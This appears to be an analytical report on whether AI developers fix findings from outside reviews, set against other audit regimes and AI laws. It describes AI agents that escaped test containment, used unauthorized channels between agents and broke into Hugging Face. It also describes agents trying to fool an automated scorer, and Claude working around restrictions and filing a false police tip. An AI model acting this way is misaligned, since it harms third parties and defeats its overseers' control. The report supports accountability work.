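In the August report, as with the survey, Anthropic's wording was more reassuring than its evidence. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been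 more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this risk.

### Instructions instead of retraining

A developer can sometimes respond to a finding by giving the model new instructions, without retraining it. For example, if testers find that a model often fails to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file, the developer could add an instruction to its own coding agent telling the model to report them.

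Adding an instruction to the coding agent would be quick, and the developer could easily change it if it caused problems. But it would apply only to that agent, so other companies that build products on the same model would have to write their own instructions. It also depends on the model following it every time, much as a hospital's new policy depends on staff remembering it. Retraining could fix the problem in every product, though it might also create new problems. With either repair, the developer's own assessment is weaker evidence than an outside count like METR's for gpt-oss.

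### A small and self-selected sample

The public cases come almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both chose to let in outside reviewers. METR wrote most of the detailed reviews and also conducted an investigation at OpenAI in July 2026. Anthropic (2025) called METR's first review a pilot of "a potential future accountability process". Developers that invite reviewers and let them publish are probably more willing than others to act on the findings. The gpt-oss figure of eight out of 17 also covers only one release, so it can't be used as an estimate for the industry.

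The developers also have some control over what reviewers publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessors sign nondisclosure agreements and that OpenAI approves their publications to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay the assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

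Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report but didn't, and METR says the only redaction was to reword one minor issue. METR was also free to tell people that the review was under way, so they might have noticed if it had never appeared. Anthropic had the same veto over a shorter review in October, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions.

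In March, METR said it wanted to let developers redact only sensitive details. But according to its November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether this affected important evidence. Readers learned METR's conclusions and which kinds of evidence were missing, but they couldn't check most of the reasoning.

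Outside reviews can also miss problems in areas they don't cover. METR reviewed the parts of the August report about misalignment and automated research. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the same report disclosed a gap in the coverage of one of Anthropic's classifiers, related to chemical and biological weapons, that the company didn't notice for eleven months.

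## AI incidents of 2026 and the promised repairs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release review like METR's of gpt-oss wouldn't have covered it. But OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour about six weeks earlier.

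### Six weeks of warnings

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using an unauthorized channel to communicate with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
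| July 5 | After a server fails, responders find signs of a serious compromise and open a security incident |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own models |

OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found on July 5 before it resumed the tests, but the agents then used a different one. The repair had not addressed the agents' tendency to look for weaknesses. On July 17, OpenAI was still unaware of its part in the intrusion and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

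### Why the May observation went no further

OpenAI hasn't fully explained this. In its account of May, OpenAI doesn't name the team or mention that the team told anyone else. It acknowledges that in early July the agents' channel and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although the responders on June 27 had recognized the channel. The information therefore seems to have been lost both among the people handling incidents and between them and the team that saw the behaviour in May.

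The action plan in the same report suggests a reason. OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that specialists from several teams may have to respond. In August it was still developing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate. Its examples include unauthorized coordination between agents, which the team saw in May. Without such a rule, the team would have had to decide for itself whether to report what it saw.

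The behaviour may also have seemed familiar. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, quotes an employee admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

Judging by OpenAI's account, nobody turned the observation into a finding with a deadline and a person responsible for it. Something similar happened to the warnings about helicopters near Reagan National Airport, although staff there did make formal proposals.

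### The plan of August 26

OpenAI's action plan covers four areas: security and containment, monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) and incident response. The table sorts the plan's 34 numbered items by their wording. An item counts as "done" if OpenAI described the measure as already in place, "under way" if OpenAI said it was building or extending something, and "intended" if OpenAI said it would do something.

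| Area | Done | Under way | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Alignment | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Incident response | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 23 | 5 |

The sorting is rough because some items mix finished and unfinished work. For example, OpenAI had extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing, but its goal was to cover every use where a model is connected to tools. The finished items include a rule that high-risk code must run in isolated environments, and a system that alerts staff around the clock. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

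OpenAI also listed its incident-response items under "Changes made", although they describe what a new protocol "will" do. The protocol is supposed to define what staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. These repairs are the most relevant to the lost warning from May, and they were the furthest from completion.

None of the plan's 34 items has a completion date, and the plan doesn't name an outside verifier. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings about the incident, but OpenAI doesn't say that CrowdStrike will check the repairs. OpenAI relies on a group of its own safety leaders and on the Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit's board.

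The committee has some power. Its chair testified in court that it had twice formally requested delays to model releases. But its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff. The group also couldn't determine whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier incidents.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* is the closest thing to a public status page, with updates grouped under July, August and September. To find out whether a particular repair is finished, readers need something more like the Bangladesh Accord's published plans, which gave the status of each item.

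OpenAI makes one specific claim about effectiveness, which is that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is the company's own estimate, and it concerns behaviour OpenAI already knew to look for.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, praised some of the plan's practical measures but argued that OpenAI was treating a deeper problem as a routine one. Researchers similarly warned in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone wouldn't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable. Five of the plan's six finished items are security controls, which don't change how the agents behave. It was reasonable to start with them, since an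 organization can cut off internet access much faster than it can change models' behaviour.

### Two pauses and a progress report

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

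According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, two days after publishing a plan it had mostly not yet carried out. OpenAI may have completed the parts that mattered for that run. But the group objected that the company was improvising safeguards because its safety framework didn't yet specify any for models with such strong hacking abilities.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Containment had failed again within a month of the action plan. In June, OpenAI's staff had let the test continue, but this time its monitors detected the problem and the company stopped work. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's response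 has improved, although it comes from the company itself.

OpenAI published a longer account of its safeguards on November 18. Several measures that it had been working on in August were now, by its own account, in use:

| August 26 | November 18 |
|---|---|
| Aims to monitor all uses in which a model is connected to tools | Monitors all internal uses involving tools |
| Is developing a way to stop tests quickly | Can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt |
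| Is moving towards continuous red-teaming by AI agents | Has teams of its models try to escape or reach the internet |

EconoTimes' summary of the November account doesn't mention the promised escalation rules, but it does describe a new way for employees to flag safety incidents for possible publication.

Outsiders have tested at least one of these repairs. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR announced on October 22 that they had found new vulnerabilities. A developer that monitors every use of a model can therefore still miss some of what the model does wrong.

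According to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, OpenAI also announced on November 16 that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. That could help with future products, but it would miss the kind of model that did most of the damage in July unless it also covers internal research models.

California sued OpenAI the same day. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state claims that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of these incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026). It also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, *California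 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

These are allegations, and the incidents probably vary widely in severity. But if the numbers are right, the public knew about roughly a third of them and had a detailed repair plan for one. California is asking for a court order requiring safeguards, which could make some of OpenAI's promises enforceable.

### Six days at OpenAI

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, METR proposed independent investigations of such incidents. It wanted AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented 44 incidents across several developers in a May report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

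The next day, METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on the terms of an investigation. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist carried it out and published the results on August 26, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They got only part of what METR had proposed:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators got |
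|---|---|
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main one |
| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Analysis of how training produced the behaviour | Out of scope |
| A judgement on whether the planned repairs address the causes | Out of scope |

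OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, and almost all the data came from the last week. The investigation had seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. It therefore didn't cover the May warning, OpenAI's handling of the incident or its action plan.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators disclosed one redaction, about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. They wrote that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

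The main criticism is that an investigation on these terms isn't independent. In Common Dreams, two experts point out that the only outsiders known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise.

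The criticism is right about who controlled the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could have refused to take part, though the researchers reached their own conclusions. METR may also need OpenAI's cooperation for future work. Government inquiries don't have all of these limits. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and said its decision to keep testing after the warnings was reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

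Even so, the investigation produced information that OpenAI's report lacks. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack. They also quoted the agents' reasoning at length, whereas Mowshowitz found almost none of it in OpenAI's report.

OpenAI said the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their test online, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hiding the solutions better would do little to prevent this, so OpenAI would also need to protect the scorer and the records of what agents do.

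OpenAI cooperated more than the original terms required. It had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice when they needed better data. The report came out 36 days after OpenAI's first disclosure, while the NTSB took almost a year to finish its investigation of the Reagan National collision. A quick, narrow investigation is useful if a fuller one follows, and METR's proposal allows for both. But what the investigators called an "excellent precedent" would be a poor one if other developers treated six days as enough.

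### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own records on July 23. It found signs that Claude had reached the internet and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. A review of 481 million transcripts found four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude was told in these tests that it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected.

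Anthropic's repairs resembled OpenAI's. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI's action plan has no such condition for closing the work.

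It is unclear whether Anthropic also missed warnings. On August 10, members of Congress asked whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed unusual activity before July 23. Anthropic didn't address the question in its reply, and they asked again in a follow-up letter posted by Rep. Casar's office.

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed further incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

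In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so the direct harm was small. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). OpenAI had traced a far more serious intrusion to its own models within about a week, but Hugging Face had already announced that intrusion. A false tip marked as spam is much easier to overlook, so a developer that relies on victims to complain will probably miss similar incidents.

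Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations, whereas in July it had stopped only the cybersecurity evaluations. This is a strong fix because a model without internet access can't submit a false tip, however it behaves. But it also makes some tests less realistic, which gives Anthropic a reason to restore access eventually. If it does, the protection would again depend on Claude respecting restrictions and on Anthropic noticing when it doesn't.

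## Which arrangements go with findings being fixed

OpenAI's August 2026 repair plan had no due dates and no outside verifier. Most older systems for following up findings have at least one of these. They also differ in who pays the finder and in what happens if the recipient of a finding does nothing.

| Arrangement | Who finds, and who pays them | Must the recipient reply? | Deadline for the fix | Who verifies | What is public | If the recipient does nothing | Best available fix rate (and who judged it) |
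|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Investigators, paid by the government | Only the Transportation Secretary, in 90 days | None | The NTSB, mostly from what recipients report | Recommendations, replies and status | The NTSB records a refusal | 82% of closed recommendations, 1967–2025 (NTSB) |
| Bank examiners (OCC) | Examiners, paid by the regulator | Yes, privately | Set for each finding | Examiners | Nothing about individual findings | Examiners may escalate, up to a legal order | About 72% of 6,775 findings from 2018–2023 closed within two years (OCC) |
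| PCAOB | Inspectors, paid by the regulator | No, but a silent firm fails | 12 months | PCAOB staff and Board | Only unresolved criticisms of quality control | The Board publishes the criticism | 66% of 101 reports had every criticism resolved, 2024 (PCAOB) |
| Bangladesh Accord and its successor | Engineers, paid by clothing brands | Yes, with a corrective action plan | Set for each item | The engineers, on site | Progress on repairs | The factory can lose its Accord customers | 81% of 156,325 findings, June 2026 (engineers) |
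| Project Zero | Researchers, paid by Google | No | 90 days | The vendor, often with Project Zero's help | Details of the flaw, after the fix or the deadline | Project Zero publishes the unfixed flaw | 85% of 1,927 reports fixed in 90 days, 2015–2025 (Google) |
| CISA's list, for federal agencies | Anyone; CISA selects the flaws | Agencies report progress | Typically three weeks | Agencies themselves | The list | No penalty | 54% of critical flaws with a one-week deadline fixed on time, 2023 (Bitsight) |
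| EU platform audits | Auditors, paid by the platform | Yes, in one month | None | The next year's auditor | The audit and the reply, with redactions | The Commission may investigate | No overall rate. Google had fixed 11 of 21 problems (52%) during its 2025 audit (EY) |
| Review of gpt-oss | METR, invited by OpenAI | No | The model's release | METR | METR's count and some of OpenAI's reasons | No set consequence | 8 of 17 recommendations (47%), 2025 (METR) |
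| OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's own staff | No | None | OpenAI | The plan and some updates | No set consequence | 6 of 34 items (18%) in place when OpenAI published the plan, August 2026 (OpenAI) |

The rates in the last column can't be ranked against each other. The PCAOB counts whole reports, not single criticisms. The NTSB's 82 percent excludes recommendations that are still open. METR mostly asked for new experiments, while Project Zero asks for software patches, so the gap between 47 and 85 percent is very weak evidence of whether deadlines work.

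No rate exists for some questions. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) gathered public records on 3,756 software flaws with dated evidence of exploitation. Only 590 (16 percent) also had a dated patch. None included the date someone reported the flaw to the vendor, so the records can't show how long vendors took to respond.

Comparisons within a single system and a few experiments are more useful. They suggest that cost is the best predictor of which findings recipients fix. The best-supported way to get more findings fixed is to have an independent finder report to someone willing to impose a penalty.

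### Cheap fixes come first

By April 2017, engineers in Bangladesh had confirmed repairs for about twice the share of electrical findings as of structural ones. Both kinds fell under the same inspection programme and carried the same penalty, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the repair work itself. The US teaching hospital that tracked its corrective actions likewise completed a larger share of the weak actions than of the strong ones.

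Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that the flaws left unfixed are more dangerous than the fix rate implies. Software companies choose what to fix by cost as well as severity, so the flaws they leave tend to be in the basic design, where a repair affects everything built on top. Attackers often value those flaws for the same reason. A company that fixes 60 flaws out of 100 may therefore have removed much less than 60 percent of the danger. Sistany does not measure this effect, and concedes that some cheap repairs close holes that are very valuable to attackers.

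Cost doesn't fully explain which findings get fixed. The FAA declined to send its inspectors a new reminder about airline mergers, even though it would have cost almost nothing. Yet some expensive fixes do get made. Railroads installed positive train control after Congress required it, and Bangladeshi factories had completed 74 percent of their structural repairs by June 2026. Cost seems to matter most when nobody can make the organization that receives a finding pay for the fix.

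### Publicity needs an audience

The strongest evidence that publicity helps comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which in 2009 began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. OSHA used a cutoff to decide which cases to publicize, so *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) could compare the effects of similar cases on either side. After a press release, other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

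This large effect was on other employers, and the result doesn't show that the named workplace fixed its own problems any faster. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect.

This would help explain why publicity works unevenly. Didion Milling, a private company, wrote to the Chemical Safety Board within weeks of a public rebuke. The FAA, which has no customers to lose, turned down ADS-B In for years in public letters. X published 12 refusals to its auditor and had no obvious trouble with its users over them. Banks closed most of their OCC findings within two years without any publicity.

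### Deadlines that someone counts

The best evidence that deadlines help is that federal agencies, which had to fix exploited flaws by CISA's dates, met those dates more often than organizations that didn't have to. But CISA didn't assign the deadlines at random, so something else about the agencies may explain the difference.

The repair deadline for the Fern Hollow Bridge failed because nobody tracked it. In Bangladesh, people did track the deadlines, but many repairs took longer than the time allowed. Project Zero avoids both problems because it publishes vulnerabilities on a fixed day and most vendors can write a patch in 90 days.

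No experiment in this area has varied only the deadline, so the evidence for deadlines is weaker than the evidence for independent auditors.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires highly polluting plants to commission a private audit every year. The auditor measures a plant's emissions in three seasons and sends the results to the state regulator. The plant traditionally chose and paid the auditor.

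Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. They studied 473 plants and randomly picked about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
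- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, which was often less than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors presumably skipped the measurements. The new system cut false passes by 80 percent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result.

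Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few comparison plants with extremely high readings account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the top 0.5 percent of readings, the difference fell to 0.14 but remained statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

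Plants seem to have responded to the risk of punishment. When a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10 percent of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70 percent. The dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest audit, made almost all of the reductions.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which one mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the benefits could shrink over a longer period if auditors and the engineers checking them began to collude.

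Auditors of EU platforms are in much the same position as auditors under Gujarat's old system, because the platform chooses, pays and can replace them. Large accounting firms have more reputation to protect than small pollution auditors, but Duflo and colleagues doubt that reputation is enough without oversight. The Accord's engineers were closer to the auditors under Gujarat's new system, since factories neither hired nor paid them.

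The repeat measurements in Gujarat checked the auditors' work rather than repairs. Checks on repairs clearly catch false claims, as they did at the Bangladeshi factories and the IRS. Recipients who expect a check probably do better work, but neither case had a comparison group without checks.

### What inspections with penalties achieve

California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some employers in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't. Inspected employers had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

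They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' own logs because inspectors often make employers keep better logs. Recorded injuries can then rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer.

The study measured injuries, so it doesn't give a fix rate. Levine told Congress that employers might have improved because they fixed a violation, learned something from the inspector or paid more attention to safety. Only the first depends on following up a finding.

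A larger federal trial found a smaller effect. It covered 13,251 workplaces eligible for a lottery for OSHA inspections between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, serious injuries fell by 4 percent at the workplaces OSHA inspected, over the inspection year and the next three. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version, puts the reduction at 9 percent over five years. This estimate may be higher partly because it adjusts for comparison workplaces that OSHA inspected later.

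Li and Singleton (2017) also found a benefit, using a different method, in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*. They compared workplaces just above and just below the injury-rate cutoff that OSHA used to target inspections. They estimated that an inspection prevented 1.6 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, counting only injuries that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer.

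But more inspections by a powerful regulator don't always achieve much. In a second Gujarat experiment, the regulator gave extra random inspections to 481 of 960 plants, according to J-PAL, a research network. The regulator could close plants or cut off their utilities. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that doubling the inspection rate raised compliance only slightly. They think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When it chose which plants to visit, the regulator might make ten visits a year to those it expected to be dirtiest, while half of all plants got less than one. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as random ones.

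Private buyers, as well as governments, can enforce safety rules. *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau, 2020) reports a trial with 84 Bangladeshi garment factories and the foreign brands that bought from them. The brands enforced a legal requirement for safety committees at 41 randomly selected factories. Compliance and measures of physical safety improved only at the better-managed factories. At the badly managed ones, workers' job satisfaction fell. A penalty can therefore fail when the recipient doesn't know how to fix the problem.

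It can also fail because nobody uses it, as happened with the Fed and Silicon Valley Bank.

### Asking for less

Auditors and investigators can raise the share of their findings that get fixed by asking only for changes the organization will accept, as some investigators at England's patient-safety body described doing. The organization can also limit what they may ask for, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

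Recommendations that are implemented more often can reduce risk less. Suppose a fire inspector can recommend either sprinklers or staff training to ten factories. Five would install the sprinklers, and nine would run the training. If sprinklers cut a factory's fire risk by 60 percent and training cuts it by 10 percent, recommending sprinklers would remove more than three times as much risk in total, even though the inspector's implementation rate would be 50 percent instead of 90 percent.

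An organization can also raise its fix rate by looking for fewer problems. Sistany points out that a software company can do this by scanning less of its code or setting a higher bar for what counts as a finding. Sistany recommends publishing the scope of the search alongside the rate, so that readers can see when an improvement comes from looking less.

### Famous failures

The best-documented cases are also unrepresentative, so they show how an unfixed finding can lead to disaster but not how often it does. Investigators reconstructed the history of the Fern Hollow Bridge because it collapsed, and the Fed published its findings on Silicon Valley Bank because the bank failed. Bridges that are still standing despite overdue repairs rarely get such a detailed history, and findings at surviving banks stay secret.

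The response to an accident can also look more effective than it was. Levine notes that injury rates usually fall soon after a spike, whether or not an inspector visits. So if OpenAI's agents cause fewer incidents in the year after the Hugging Face intrusion, that alone will be weak evidence that the repairs worked.

Voluntary programmes can look better than they are because of who joins. OSHA has one for employers with good safety practices, and its members have injury rates far below average. But an employer needs a below-average rate to join and to stay in, so members would have low rates even if the programme did nothing. Similarly, if AI developers that invite outside reviewers have better safety records, the reviews may not be the reason.

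## What current AI rules require after a finding

Suppose an outside tester tells a large AI developer that its model's safeguards against biological misuse fail in long conversations, but nobody has yet used the flaw to cause harm. California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced models mostly leave the repair to the developer's own safety policy. EU law requires developers to reduce serious risks, and a voluntary accord signed at the White House calls for companies to fix the problems they identify, but neither sets a deadline in days.

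These rules combine several duties that are easy to confuse. One is to report incidents, which applies only after something has gone wrong. Others are to publish a safety framework describing how the developer manages risk, and to undergo an outside audit. A developer could do all of this and still leave a broken safeguard unrepaired, unless the rules also require it to fix the flaw.

| Text | Must an outsider look? | Must the developer reply to the finding? | Deadline for the fix | Who checks the fix | What the public sees |
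|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, since January 2026) | No | No | None | Nobody in particular | The safety framework and a report on each new model |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | No | No | None | Nobody in particular | Much the same as in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois, from January 2027) | Yes, every year from 2028 | None listed | None listed | The next year's auditor could | The framework, model reports and audit results |
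| EU AI Act and code of practice | Usually, if the developer signed the code | Only to the regulator | Before release, if the developer judges the risk unacceptable | The regulator can | Summaries, where needed |
| White House accord | Yes | No | None | An internal team and a board committee | A roadmap for safety controls |

### California and New York

Most of SB 53's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the law mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk, be more open about how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain incidents. The law states that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

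The tester's finding probably wouldn't count as a reportable incident. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model if that causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The report must cover what happened and why it qualifies, but the law doesn't require a repair plan.

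The framework, which a large developer must publish and comply with, is more useful. It must describe how the company uses outside assessors, decides whether its safeguards are adequate and responds to incidents. The law doesn't prescribe what those practices should be, so a company could write that it rarely uses outside assessors.

This creates an indirect duty to fix. If a developer promises in its framework to fix serious findings within 30 days, it breaks the law by missing that deadline. The state's attorney general can then seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025). If the developer promises only to "consider" outside findings, the attorney general has almost nothing to enforce, so a cautious company lawyer has a reason to keep the promise vague. The developer can also change a promise later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification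 within 30 days.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could deter developers from claiming to have fixed problems when they haven't, as auditors found the IRS had done. A developer that announced it had repaired the biological safeguard, knowing that it hadn't, would risk a penalty even though the law never required the repair.

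The developer's own safety staff have a stronger right to an answer than the tester does. Large developers must let them report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must give whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. Directors and officers must see these reports and responses at least quarterly. This reporting channel would have suited the OpenAI team that noticed agents reaching the internet in May 2026, but someone on the team would have had to choose to use it.

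New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates a state register of companies. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. Being barred from New York would hurt far more than a fine, but the bar applies to developers that fail to file a statement or pay their share of the costs, not to those that leave a finding unfixed.

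The more promising feature of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) is the oversight office it creates in the state's Department of Financial Services. The National Law Review considers the office a distinguishing feature of the act. The department already examines banks, so it has experience following up on findings. The act's rulemaking section might let the office ask developers for more detail about repairs.

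### Yearly audits in Illinois

On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which requires a yearly independent audit. California and New York don't require one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley (2026) sees this as a move from making companies document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work, and compares the Illinois requirement with the EU's audits of online platforms.

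But the auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. In the example, the auditor could check whether the company handled the tester's report as its framework required. If the framework had no requirements for such reports, the company could pass the audit with the safeguard still broken. Facebook's auditor similarly let the platform define a "timely" response.

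LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarizes the law's audit rules, which cover access, reporting, record-keeping and publishing the results. The summary lists neither a deadline for repairs nor a duty to answer the auditor point by point, which EU platforms have. Publication could still pressure a developer to fix problems. A second audit could show whether the same problems remain, but yearly audits start in 2028, so that evidence won't exist until about 2029.

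After Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns, lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified who may audit and what an audit should include, Rewind 93.5 reported. Some industry groups still object to the audits.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Carahsoft, a technology vendor, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of annual revenue for the smallest companies the audit rule covers, which bring in $500 million a year. Most of the companies that signed the White House accord bring in many times that, so the embarrassment of a published violation would probably matter more to them than the fine.

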